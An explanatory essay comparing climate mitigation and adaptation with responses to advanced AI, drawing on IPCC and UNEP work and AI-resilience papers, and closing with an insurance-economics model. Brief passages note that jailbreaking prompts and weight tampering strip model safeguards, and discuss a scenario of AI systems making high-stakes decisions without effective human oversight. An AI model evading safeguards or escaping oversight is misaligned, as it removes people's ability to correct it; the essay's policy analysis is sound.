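# Mitigation and adaptation as responses to climate change and to advanced AI

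## What do mitigation and adaptation mean in climate policy, and where does adaptation stop working?

Governments respond to climate change in two broad ways, mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation lowers the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, mainly by getting people to burn less coal, oil and gas, through measures such as wind farms and carbon taxes. Adaptation reduces the harm that a given amount of warming does, through measures such as sea walls, drought-tolerant crops and heat warnings. In recent years some researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the same distinction to advanced AI. They ask how much of the danger a society should remove at its source, by changing which systems companies build and release, and how much it can absorb by changing itself. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the two terms mean in climate policy and on what climate research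 has found about where adaptation stops helping.

### Two definitions and a remainder

The standard definitions come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. Its *Glossary* defines mitigation as "a human intervention to reduce emissions or enhance the sinks of greenhouse gases". A sink is anything that removes these gases from the air, such as a growing forest. Adaptation, for human societies, is "adjustment to actual or expected climate and its effects" to moderate harm or exploit opportunities. The IPCC uses "residual risk" for the risk that remains after mitigation and adaptation. Economists who measure harm rather than risk tend to speak of "residual damage".

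A port city might have a flood wall three metres above today's sea level, on a coast where a storm surge of 2.5 metres comes about once a century. In its 2021 assessment of the physical science, the IPCC projected roughly 0.4 metres of global sea-level rise by 2100 on its lowest emissions path and roughly 0.8 metres on its highest. The wall would hold back the hundred-year surge after a rise of 0.4 metres, when the surge would reach 2.9 metres, but not after a rise of 0.8 metres, when it would reach 3.3 metres. Mitigation accounts for that difference, and nearly all of it comes from emission cuts that other places make.

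Adaptation is what the city does to limit the damage from whatever sea-level rise occurs. It might raise the wall to 3.5 metres, which would stop the hundred-year surge on either path. Residual damage is what remains after mitigation and adaptation. Even if the world cuts emissions and the city raises its wall, a rarer surge of more than 3.1 metres still floods the centre, the fishing quarter outside the wall floods every few winters, and the beach disappears. Up to about 2050, the two emissions paths produce nearly the same sea level because oceans and ice respond slowly to heat, so the city has to do the first part of the work however much emissions are cut.

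In disaster planning and in much writing on AI, "mitigation" can mean any measure that lowers a risk, including a flood wall. Its meaning in climate policy is narrower, and a comparison between climate change and AI only makes sense if the word keeps that narrower meaning.

The words "actual or expected" in the IPCC's definition cover two different ways of adapting. A city can build a flood wall reactively, after a flood, or proactively, because a projection shows that one is coming. Proactive adaptation requires a forecast good enough to act on, and some of the money will be spent on the wrong thing. Reactive adaptation wastes less, since the city has seen where the water comes in, but it has to go through the first disaster to find out. It also works only if that disaster leaves people and institutions able to respond. For natural systems, the IPCC leaves the word "expected" out of its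 definition. A forest or a reef adjusts only to a climate it has already experienced, although people can sometimes help it adjust.

Adaptations also differ in how deeply they change a system. The IPCC calls adaptation incremental if it keeps the essence of a system intact, such as adding half a metre to the wall, and transformational if it changes the system's fundamental attributes, such as moving the port district inland and giving the land back to the marsh. The line between them is not sharp, since the IPCC allows that small steps can add up to a transformation. Cities usually choose the wall first because it lets everyone stay where they are. An adjustment can also make things worse, which the IPCC calls maladaptation. For instance, a wall can encourage people to build on the flood plain behind it.

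### How adaptation gained formal standing, and how little money came with it

The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change includes both responses but gives mitigation priority. Its objective, set out in Article 2, is to stabilize greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate. Article 4 commits all parties to plan for adaptation and requires richer ones to help particularly vulnerable developing countries pay for it. For years afterward, many negotiators and campaigners avoided discussing adaptation because they feared it would sound like giving up on emission cuts.

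Governments were slow to build institutions for adaptation. Parties to the Kyoto Protocol, the convention's first treaty with binding emission targets, established an Adaptation Fund in 2001 but launched it only in 2007. At Cancún in 2010, governments agreed that adaptation deserved the same priority as mitigation. In Article 7 of the 2015 Paris Agreement, they set a global goal on adaptation, to enhance adaptive capacity, strengthen resilience and reduce vulnerability, and asked every country to plan accordingly. They also recognized in that article that more mitigation can reduce the need for adaptation. The adaptation goal contains no number, unlike the agreement's temperature goal, which refers to 1.5°C and 2°C.

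The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates the shortfall in adaptation finance each year. It released its 2026 *Adaptation Gap Report*, titled *Ready? Not*, on 4 November (allAfrica, 2026). UNEP estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035, or $420 billion with inflation, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026). Developed countries provided between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in public adaptation finance to developing countries in 2024, about $1 billion more than the year before, and 55 per cent of the total was loans. The estimated need is therefore about ten times the public finance provided, although this compares a 2035 need with 2024 payments.

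Both figures in that ratio are uncertain. The $305 billion leaves out most of what private firms would have to spend, which could add another $260 billion a year in the 2030s, as Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* noted. Some of the money counted as adaptation finance may also contribute little to adaptation. UNEP examined 111 investments across 13 funds and facilities and found a strong adaptation rationale in only 15; in 75, resilience was a secondary benefit. The estimates also change between editions. UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (2025) put the need at $310 billion based on modelled costs and $365 billion based on countries' own plans, with flows of $26 billion in 2023. The reported increase of $1 billion to at least $28.2 billion implies a 2023 figure of about $27.2 billion, so UNEP has probably revised its 2023 estimate, and comparing the two editions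 directly would overstate the growth.

At COP30, the yearly conference of the convention's parties, held in Brazil in 2025, governments called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035. That would bring annual flows to between $85 billion and $120 billion, or 20 to 29 per cent of the estimated need, according to Global Issues' *'The world is not ready'* (2026). For the poorest countries and small islands, tripled funding could cover between 49 and 84 per cent of the need.

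COP31, in Antalya, Türkiye, made little progress on this. It ended on 22 November 2026, two days late and without an overall political agreement, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The commitment to triple survives, but the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that countries did not agree on a baseline or on a way to track progress, which makes the commitment hard to enforce. New pledges to the Adaptation Fund came to about $50 million, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

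Delegates agreed to move the Adaptation Fund fully under the Paris Agreement and adopted a road map for testing indicators of progress on adaptation, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. The wider pact failed largely because of a dispute about mitigation, over whether the text should name fossil fuels, and the proposed political road map on adaptation finance failed with it.

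### Hard and soft limits

More money would help adaptation only up to a point. The IPCC defines an adaptation limit as the point at which adapting can no longer protect an actor's objectives from intolerable risk. At a hard limit, no adaptive action would avoid that risk. At a soft limit, options may exist but are not currently available, perhaps because they cost too much or because nobody has the authority to carry them out. A soft limit can therefore move if those options become available. Limits also depend on the actor and what that actor finds intolerable, so a flood that marks a limit for a smallholder may not mark one for an insurer.

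Soft limits depend on more than wealth. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) gives the example of Caracol, a Mayan city-state that went through two similar droughts. It showed few signs of breakdown during the first, but the second coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The largest difference appears to be that the city was suffering from war and inequality during the second drought. One ancient city is weak evidence, but the case suggests that the damage from a shock depends on the condition of the society as well as the size of the shock.

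Hard limits are easiest to see in nature. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–27 February 2022* (2022) reports the IPCC's finding that many natural systems are already near their hard limits and that more will reach them as warming continues. Warm-water corals are the standard example. They get most of their food from algae that live with them. After some weeks of unusual heat they expel the algae and turn white, and they starve if the heat persists. In its 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, the IPCC projected that reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 per cent at 2°C. Kemp, drawing on a later assessment of tipping points, lists the die-off of low-latitude reefs among the changes with a high likelihood of starting between 1.5°C and 2°C. People can shade or restock a few reefs, but nobody has a way to do this across an ocean. People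 in a fishing village beside the reef may be able to find other work, so the reef's hard limit could be a soft one for them.

On low-lying islands, adaptation may reach its limit when drinking water runs short, well before the sea covers the land. Many atolls depend on a thin underground layer of rainwater that floats on salt water. Waves that wash over the island add salt to this layer, and if they return before rain has flushed it out, the wells stay undrinkable. The IPCC treats scarce fresh water as a potential hard limit for small islands above 1.5°C of warming. Desalination and artificially raised land delay that limit for islands that can afford them. Regions that depend on snowmelt face a similar problem, and by 2°C farmers in many current growing areas will find it challenging to grow several staple crops, as the IPCC told delegates at a UN workshop.

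The human body limits how far people can adapt to heat. People shed heat mainly by sweating, and sweat cools only if it evaporates. Wet-bulb temperature, measured by a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air moving over it, is the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce in the surrounding air. In *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010), Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber reasoned that because human skin is about 35°C, the body can no longer lose heat to the air if the wet-bulb temperature stays above that for several hours. Even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water would then overheat and die. They calculated that some regions would begin to meet such conditions at about 7°C of global warming.

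Laboratory work has since found that people start to overheat at much lower wet-bulb temperatures. In *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*, Daniel Vecellio, Tony Wolf and colleagues (2022) had volunteers do light activity in a climate chamber. They raised the heat or humidity in steps until the volunteers' core temperature began to climb without levelling off. This happened at wet-bulb temperatures of 30 to 31°C in warm, humid air, and at 25 to 28°C in hot, dry air, where people cannot sweat fast enough to cool themselves.

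Sherwood and Huber's 35°C is the point of certain death for someone at rest, while the chamber results mark the point at which body temperature starts to rise uncontrollably in people who are moving about. Someone who leaves the heat at that stage recovers. The lower figures are more useful for judging whether a labourer can work a harvest, but they come from young, healthy people, who can tolerate more heat than the old or the sick. Air conditioning removes the limit for anyone indoors with a power supply. So although this physiological limit is as hard as any in the climate literature, for many households it is a soft limit that depends on paying for electricity.

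This is why adaptation specialists do not present adaptation as a replacement for emission cuts. LSE's *Adaptation does not keep pace with increasing climate impacts* calls strong decarbonisation indispensable for keeping adaptation feasible. The port city that can afford a wall for 0.4 metres of sea-level rise may also be able to afford one for 0.8 metres, but at some sea level its only remaining option is to relocate. Kemp notes that irreversible loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet is likely at about 2°C of warming, and that the ice would not return even if temperatures later fell to today's level.

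### The speed of warming

The 1992 convention addresses the speed of warming as well as its level. Under Article 2, greenhouse gases should stabilise within a time frame that allows ecosystems to adapt naturally, protects food production and lets economic development continue. Forests can migrate and cities can rebuild to a greater degree if 2°C of warming takes a thousand years than if it takes a century.

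Engineering and politics determine how fast adaptation can happen. London did not have a working Thames Barrier until 1982, 29 years after the North Sea flood of 1953. If the sea rises by 4 millimetres a year, close to the recent rate, it rises about 12 centimetres in 29 years. At 12 millimetres a year, a rate that the IPCC's highest-emission projections reach late this century, it rises about 35 centimetres, and a barrier that was high enough when it was designed could be too low by the time it opens.

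The time between shocks also matters. In *Spatial and temporal patterns of mass bleaching of corals in the Anthropocene*, Terry Hughes and colleagues (2018) found that the typical gap between severe bleaching events across a hundred reefs had shrunk from 25–30 years in the early 1980s to about six years. Even the fastest-growing corals need a decade or more to recover, so a reef that could survive any one of these heatwaves can still die from several in succession.

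Kemp gives two extreme cases of rapid warming. In the first, the planet warms by 6°C by the end of this century, about ten times faster than it warmed during the End-Permian extinction, the worst in the fossil record. This case is very unlikely, and Kemp also reports that cheap renewable energy has made the worst emissions scenario increasingly unlikely. The second case better isolates the effect of speed. Governments might one day cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or a pandemic then stopped the injections, decades of warming would arrive within years. Greenhouse gas concentrations would be the same with or without the interruption, so the added danger would come from the lack of time to adjust.

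### Loss and damage

Climate negotiators use "loss and damage" for the harm that mitigation and adaptation fail to prevent. The IPCC distinguishes two uses of the term. Capitalised, "Loss and Damage" means the political debate under the UN convention, which gained an institution, the Warsaw Mechanism, in 2013 and its own article, Article 8, in the Paris Agreement. In lower case, "losses and damages" means the harms themselves, including those without a price. UNEP counts damage to mental health, cultural heritage and biodiversity among them, and the Mail & Guardian's account of UNEP's 2026 findings adds that assessments often overlook such losses. The category includes harm beyond a hard limit to adaptation as well as harm that adaptation could have prevented, such as the drowning of a village because nobody paid for a wall.

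When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they also declared that Article 8 provides no basis for liability or compensation, so payments for loss and damage are voluntary. The Mail & Guardian reported that 119 developing countries applied for $2.8 billion in the opening round of the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, about eight times the $342 million the fund initially had to give out. The total it would need is unknown. Disaster records show that floods and landslides affected 765 million people between 2020 and 2025, 99 per cent of them in low- and middle-income countries. But UNEP cautions that the records are incomplete and that it is difficult to say how much of the damage is due to human-caused warming.

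### Three terms from AI

The comparison with AI relies on a few terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and training one costs so much that few companies attempt it. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model responds to its input. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them monitor use, refuse certain requests or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter such an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to other users. It can happen through paid access, open-weight releases, theft, or rivals working out how to build the same thing, usually for less than the first developer paid.

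## What would count as adaptation to advanced AI?

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2025) defines adaptation as changing other parts of society to reduce the harm expected from AI, while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". It calls measures that change either of those things capability-modifying interventions, which are the counterpart of mitigation. The paper itself draws the parallel with climate change. According to the paper, people who deal with the risks of fairly modest AI systems already rely largely on adaptation, whereas people worried about more advanced systems concentrate on changing or restricting the systems.

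### Five steps to a harm, and five places to intervene

The framework breaks an AI harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends one recipient a tailored, deceptive email to get a password or a file. A company develops a general-purpose model that can write such emails well (development). The model becomes available to users, including a criminal (diffusion), who uses it to automatically write emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff (use). An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's systems (initial harm). The criminal then sells files from them to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and more people die as a result (impact).

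Society can intervene just before each step, and two of these points come early enough to change the AI or its spread. Before development, a company can decline to build a system with a dangerous ability, or build it but train it to refuse requests such as the phisher's. Before diffusion, the company can keep the weights on its own servers, widen access gradually, and close the accounts of customers who break its terms of service.

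The other three points are adaptive. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. Firms can make staff names and contact details harder to find, and governments can deter some phishers with credible threats of punishment. Defence is meant to stop the criminal's emails from working once they are sent. A firm can train its staff, install tools that flag suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the harm after the criminal gets in. The firm might have planted false documents among the real ones. Its government might give engineers reasons not to work for the foreign state, since a stolen design is often of little use without people who know how to build it.

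The three adaptive labels describe where in the chain a measure takes effect, which can differ from when someone acts. False documents count as a remedy, even though they have to be on the server before the break-in. Courts punish phishers after the harm, but the paper classes punishment as avoidance because its main effect is to deter.

Analysts have some choice about where the chain starts and ends. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, considers spear phishing again, this time as a financial scam. The initial harm is now the theft of login details, spam filters are a defence, and insurance or compensation is the remedy. Compensation could in principle cancel the victim's loss entirely, but it could do much less in the weapons case, where the impact includes deaths. The same kind of intervention can therefore leave very different amounts of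 residual damage.

Bernardi and colleagues also apply the framework to three larger threats: election manipulation, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control to AI decision-makers. Their remedies include backup power for hospitals and rerunning a manipulated election, as a few countries have done after other irregularities. They intend these lists as an aid to brainstorming and make no claim about how well any of the measures would work.

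### Why control at the source may weaken

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" gives three reasons for not relying on capability-modifying interventions alone. The first is that training a model to a fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper. The computing power to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to one estimate the paper cites, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used.

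A rule covering every model above a fixed level of capability would therefore apply to more and smaller developers each year, and perhaps eventually to individuals. Bernardi and colleagues consider that impractical and undesirable. A rule covering only the most capable current models would be easier to enforce, because few companies can afford to train them. But it would stop covering a model once better ones appeared, even though the older model would be as capable as before.

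Safeguards are also unreliable. Some developers release models without any. When a model does have safeguards, small teams with its weights can cheaply remove them, and users without the weights can often get round them with carefully written prompts, a practice known as jailbreaking. Weights can also leak. The weights of Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began giving them to researchers on request.

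Finally, restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. A developer that removes knowledge of virology from a model may hinder a bioterrorist, but it also denies help to students and to scientists who study diseases. This objection would hold even if the restrictions worked perfectly. It also applies to some adaptation measures. One proposal for protecting elections is for social media platforms to require proof that an account's owner is human, which could put off people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

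The cost argument has no close parallel in climate policy. Technical progress has greatly helped climate mitigation because cheap renewable power can replace coal, whereas cheaper computing makes the hazard from AI easier to produce. This supports the case for preparing to adapt, but it does not show that adaptation will be enough.

### Resilience as the capacity to keep adapting

Some adaptation happens spontaneously, as when people grow wary of a familiar scam. Bernardi and colleagues think most of the adaptation that advanced AI requires will take planning, and they describe the process as a three-step cycle. A society identifies and assesses the risks, does the same for possible responses, and then implements the better responses and measures how well they work. It uses what it learns in the next round. They define resilience as the capacity to run this cycle.

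In the phishing case, a financial regulator might learn from a developer's tests that a new model can write convincing emails in the style of a company's managers. It could compare staff training with a rule that two people must approve every large transfer, adopt whichever works better, and then count the frauds that still occur. The earlier the regulator learns of the risk, the more time it has to respond. The paper suggests that governments could get early information from developers' reports on their use of computing power before a model exists, then from tests before release, and later from records of use and incidents. It gives one example of early action, in which two US government research agencies invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattacks because they anticipated AI tools that find software flaws.

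The other steps can be slow. A response may depend on something that has not been invented yet, as was once true of airbags. A society can also know about a danger and a suitable response and still not act, as happened for decades with smoking. Governments may lack money or staff, and countries may fail to coordinate. Harm from AI can also be hard to notice, because AI's part in it is often indirect. For example, a company that loses its files to a phisher may never find out whether a model wrote the email. Bernardi and colleagues consider the causal mechanisms of climate change and smoking simpler and better understood than those of AI.

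### Other definitions of resilience

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "resilience" more broadly, for how well a society's systems can resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. In its cyberattack examples, requiring a second proof of identity at login helps a company resist an attack. Dividing the company's network into sections helps it absorb an attack, because if one section is infected, the others can keep working. Offline backups help it recover, and reporting the incident helps it and others adapt.

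The two definitions use "adapt" differently. For Bernardi and colleagues, resilience is the capacity for adaptation, and adaptation covers everything from deterring phishers to compensating their victims. For Bengio and colleagues, adaptation is one of four parts of resilience, the part that changes a system so that it is less vulnerable to the next shock. The verb "resist" is a bigger problem, because Bengio and colleagues use it for measures that make a shock less likely or less severe before it occurs, including third-party audits that flag risks before deployment. An audit that leads a company to retrain or withhold a model changes the hazard at its source. The same report's glossary defines resilience more narrowly, without the word "resist".

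*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, published in March by the US research organisation RAND (2026), defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and proposes it as the central goal of public policy on AI. Experts disagree about how fast AI will progress and whether fast progress is desirable, and the paper calls for societies to be able to withstand a wide range of outcomes. It contrasts this with the do-nothing approach that governments took to social media and the wait-and-see approach that they now take to AI. The definition doesn't specify how much resilience should come from changing the AI and how much from changing everything else.

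A later RAND paper puts more weight on the second. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects disruptive AI accidents to become a normal part of life, and argues that a durable strategy depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them and in what setting. His suggestions are often homely. For instance, someone who lets an AI agent manage their money should keep some of it in an account that the agent cannot reach. (An AI agent is a system that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as making payments, as well as answering questions.)

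Governments that want to build resilience also need a way to measure it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring three things in a country. Vulnerability means background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity means the resources available right after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity means longer-term policies that make a shock less likely or less severe.

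Bernardi and colleagues' framework sorts measures by where they act. Gandhi and colleagues designed theirs to show how well prepared a particular country is. When they tried it on Australia, they found some apparent gaps, including in medical stockpiles. But they could not easily say whether the country's resilience was adequate, because they had no agreed standard or scores from other countries to compare it with.

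*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts this framework to companies that deploy AI agents and tests it on Microsoft's public documents. It counts acceptable-use policies that keep agents out of critical domains as part of adaptive capacity. Bernardi and colleagues place the enforcement of terms of service under diffusion, on the mitigation side. So a company that tightened its terms could report the change as a contribution to resilience under the first scheme and as a restriction on AI under the second.

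Simons and colleagues warn that resilience could become an "empty buzzword", and note that technology companies have used the term to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. The definition also affects what counts as resilience funding. Bengio and colleagues report that the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions to AI resilience. Under a broad definition, work on the models themselves could qualify. UNEP's review of adaptation investments showed a similar problem in climate finance.

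### Cases near the boundary

The definition Bernardi and colleagues use suggests a test. A measure is adaptation if it would still reduce the harm when the same model reaches the same people on the same day, and mitigation if it works only by changing the model, who gets it, or when they get it.

Road safety, cited as a precedent for adaptation, is only partly an example of it. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving count as adaptation. But seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags are parts of the car, and their AI counterpart would be a safer model. Road safety shows that a society can keep a dangerous technology and make it much less deadly, but part of the improvement came from redesigning the technology.

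Under staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and to wider groups later. This is mitigation because it changes who has the model and when, and Bernardi and colleagues list it under diffusion. They also recommend it because it gives society time to adapt, an interval that the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Its value therefore depends largely on what other people do in the meantime. A six-month delay in releasing a model that finds software flaws reduces the harm if software companies fix the flaws in that time. If they don't, most of the harm is only postponed. Slower warming also gives society time to adapt, and climate policy counts the emission cuts that slow it as mitigation.

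DNA synthesis screening would count as adaptation. It means checking each order placed with a company that makes DNA for dangerous sequences, and often checking the customer's identity too. Screening would help even if a terrorist had an AI model that could design a pathogen, because the terrorist would still need the physical material. It fits what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, which includes denying people the resources that a harmful use requires. Bengio and colleagues put screening under "resist", and Gandhi and colleagues put it under adaptive capacity.

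Whether a measure counts as adaptation depends on which hazard it responds to. Screening to stop engineered pathogens looks like adaptation only when the hazard in question is AI. A biosecurity official, whose hazard is the pathogens themselves, could reasonably call the same screening prevention, or control at the source.

Using AI for defence can involve both adaptation and mitigation. When a company uses an AI system to find and fix flaws in its software, attackers keep whatever tools they had, so this is adaptation. It also fits the glossary by Bengio and colleagues, which defines defensive technologies as those that reduce the risks from another technology without modifying it. But building the defensive system creates a capability that attackers may also come to use. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the best systems are usually more capable than widely available ones, and that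 defenders could use this lead. Defenders keep the lead only as long as attackers cannot get the same system. A defence that relies on it therefore combines adaptation with a restriction on diffusion. Whether it favours defenders in practice is a separate empirical question.

Whether a limit on AI agents counts as adaptation can depend on who imposes it. Jackson suggests that firms cap the number of orders an agent can place in an hour, so that it can't repeat one mistake thousands of times. A firm that sets such a cap on its own purchasing system has adapted to agents as they are. If the developer built the same cap into every agent it sold, that would be a capability-modifying intervention.

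Alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, is the hardest case for the framework. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of losing control to AI decision-makers, where the initial harm is that AI systems make high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. Under defence they list human approval of important decisions, audits and protection for whistleblowers, none of which change the AI itself. They then add that society could invest in ensuring that AI systems act in accordance with our wishes, even where humans cannot supervise them effectively.

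That last item appears to conflict with the paper's definition, since a system that acts differently is a different system. The conflict seems to remain even if alignment changes what a model tries to do and leaves its capabilities alone. The paper counts training a model to refuse harmful requests as capability-modifying, and that also changes what the model does more than what it could do. A better defence of the list is that the research it cites concerns oversight of capable systems. Such research is adaptation if it gives people better ways to check the decisions of an AI system already in use, and mitigation if developers use it to train a better-behaved model.

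How reassuring it is to claim that a society could adapt to a gradual loss of control depends on what counts as adaptation. If adaptation includes making the AI trustworthy, anyone making the claim is assuming a solution to much of the original problem. Otherwise the claim is much stronger, because the society would have to rely on audits, approval rules and the ability to remove AI systems from important posts. It is clearer to count changes to AI behaviour as mitigation.

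Solar geoengineering, the injection of reflective particles to cool the planet, similarly fits neither category. It is not mitigation on the IPCC's definition because it neither cuts emissions nor enhances sinks, and it is not adaptation because it changes the climate rather than adjusting to it. The closest parallel in AI may be training a model to refuse certain requests, which leaves the underlying ability in place. The ability becomes available again once someone strips this safeguard from an open-weight model, just as the suppressed warming would return if the injections stopped. Bernardi and colleagues reasonably count such safeguards as capability-modifying, since they act on the model, but the safeguards are less like closing a coal plant than that label suggests.

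### What "a given level of AI" means

The analogy is weaker when it assumes a given level of hazard. A port city can plan for 0.4 metres of sea-level rise because people can measure and project the height of the sea. The level of AI is a set of capabilities, along with who can use each one and on what terms, and it has no common unit. Nearly every capability is also available because somebody chose to build, sell or publish something, or did not protect it well enough from theft.

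Adaptation to AI has no general target because it lacks a common unit of measurement. Simons and colleagues point out that resilience is always resilience to a particular threat. A 3.5-metre sea wall stops every surge below that height, whatever storm causes it, but anti-phishing training doesn't help a hospital when attackers shut down the power grid. Planners therefore have to work from specific accounts of how harm might occur, and their plans can miss any harm those accounts leave out.

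Adaptation can also raise the level of AI. Bernardi and colleagues hope that better-adapted societies will enjoy the benefits of open-weight models with less of the harm. If that leads developers to publish weights they would otherwise have kept private, a society that adapts well will face more capable models, available to more people. In that case, holding the level of AI fixed is still useful for sorting measures, but it is a poor guide to what happens after a society adopts them. This matters less for the port city, whose wall has far less influence on the world's emissions.

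Simons and colleagues acknowledge the political objection that this vocabulary can make a technology seem inevitable and shift responsibility onto the people it affects, who are then told to adjust. The objection is strongest before a release, when a company or a government can still decide against it. It is weaker once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can reverse that, as Bengio and colleagues note. Society then has to take the capability as given, much like the carbon dioxide already in the air, except that growing forests can remove carbon dioxide and AI has no equivalent.

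Who is deciding also matters. A hospital can sensibly treat the level of AI as given, because it has about as little influence over what a developer on another continent releases as the port city has over foreign power stations. The government that regulates that developer can influence the level, so if it plans only for adaptation, it is choosing to accept whatever level the developer reaches.

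## Are mitigation and adaptation rivals or complements?

A government can regulate AI developers and also pay to prepare its hospitals, banks and power grid for what the developers release, and it has to decide how much effort to put into each. Climate economists have studied the same choice for decades. Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2013) point out in *Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?* that part of the economists' apparent disagreement comes from the word "complement".

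In the everyday sense, mitigation and adaptation are complements if it is usually best to use both, and to use more of both when expected damage is worse. Simple economic analysis supports both conditions. In a narrower sense that economists also use, two things are complements if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with printers and ink, and substitutes if they want less. Ingham and colleagues find that mitigation and adaptation are generally substitutes in this sense. *Adapting to Climate Change*, an early article on the subject in *Resources*, accordingly called the two policies both complements and substitutes.

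### Lowering the chance of a loss and lowering its size

The simplest model of the choice comes from the economics of insurance. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, compared buying insurance with self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, and self-insurance, which lowers its size. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, illustrate the difference with health, where diet and exercise make an illness less likely and early detection makes it less severe.

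A stripped-down version leaves out insurance companies and assumes a planner who cares only about average cost. The planner spends m on prevention, which lowers the probability of a disaster, p(m), and a on damage control, which lowers its size, L(a). The aim is to minimise

p(m)L(a) + m + a

The first term is the expected loss, and the other two are the planner's spending. If it is worth spending something on both, the planner should add to each until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss:

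−p′(m)L(a) = 1 and −p(m)L′(a) = 1

Here p′ and L′, both negative, are the rates at which the probability and the loss change as spending rises. A dollar of prevention saves an amount proportional to L(a), which damage control reduces, and a dollar of damage control saves an amount proportional to p(m), which prevention reduces. Each therefore makes the other less valuable. Equivalently, the cross-derivative of the expected loss, p′(m)L′(a), is positive. For example, fireproof wiring is worth less in a building with good sprinklers, and vice versa.

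If prevention gets cheaper, a planner buys more of it and less damage control. Buying some of both can still be best, because the first dollars spent on either usually achieve more than later ones.

The result depends on multiplying the two effects together, and it matters little whether one of them is a probability. *Policy tradeoffs under risk of abrupt climate change* (Tsur and Zemel, 2015) studies sudden climate events, which fit the model directly because mitigation delays or prevents the event and adaptation limits the loss if it comes. With gradual warming, mitigation mostly reduces the damage. Adaptation then removes a share of a smaller total, so each response still lowers the value of the other.

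With AI, the distinction between prevention and damage control does not match the one between mitigation and adaptation. DNA synthesis screening is adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, but it makes an engineered pandemic less likely, so it counts as prevention (m) in this model. An argument for prevention therefore supports screening as well as restrictions on AI.

A cautious planner cares about bad surprises as well as the average outcome, but this caution often doesn't favour prevention. Money spent on prevention is gone even if the disaster happens, so prevention can make the worst outcome slightly worse, while damage control makes it better. Ehrlich and Yin show that a risk-averse person should demand a larger cut in expected loss from the last dollar of prevention than from the last dollar of damage control. In *The prevention puzzle*, Bleichrodt (2022) reviews fifty years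 of work on the 1972 model and reports that researchers have struggled to get clear policy predictions from it.

### A worked example

Suppose a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would cost $1,000 million. These numbers are invented, as are the two curves, in which all amounts are in millions of dollars:

p = 0.1·exp(−m/20) and L = F + (1000 − F)·exp(−a/10)

Every $13.9 million of prevention halves the probability. Damage control cannot reduce the loss below F, but every $6.9 million spent on it halves the loss above F. Ehrlich and Yin use a curve of the same shape for losses from illness.

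| Floor F | Prevention m | Damage control a | Chance of disaster | Loss if it happens | Expected loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 23.0 | 10% | 100 | 33.0 |
| 200 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 5% | 400 | 47.7 |
| 1,000 | 32.2 | 0 | 2% | 1,000 | 52.2 |

With no floor, damage control is the better use of money, so the planner spends nothing on prevention. With a floor of 1,000, damage control achieves nothing, so the planner spends all the money on prevention. In the middle case, the two conditions above become pL = 20 and p(L − F) = 10. Subtracting the second from the first gives pF = 10, so with a floor of 200 the planner should reduce the probability to 5 per cent and the loss to 400.

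By the same algebra, the planner buys no prevention if the floor is below 100 and no damage control if it is above 500. At a floor of 500, damage control could still halve the loss, but prevention has made the disaster so unlikely that halving the loss is no longer worth the money.

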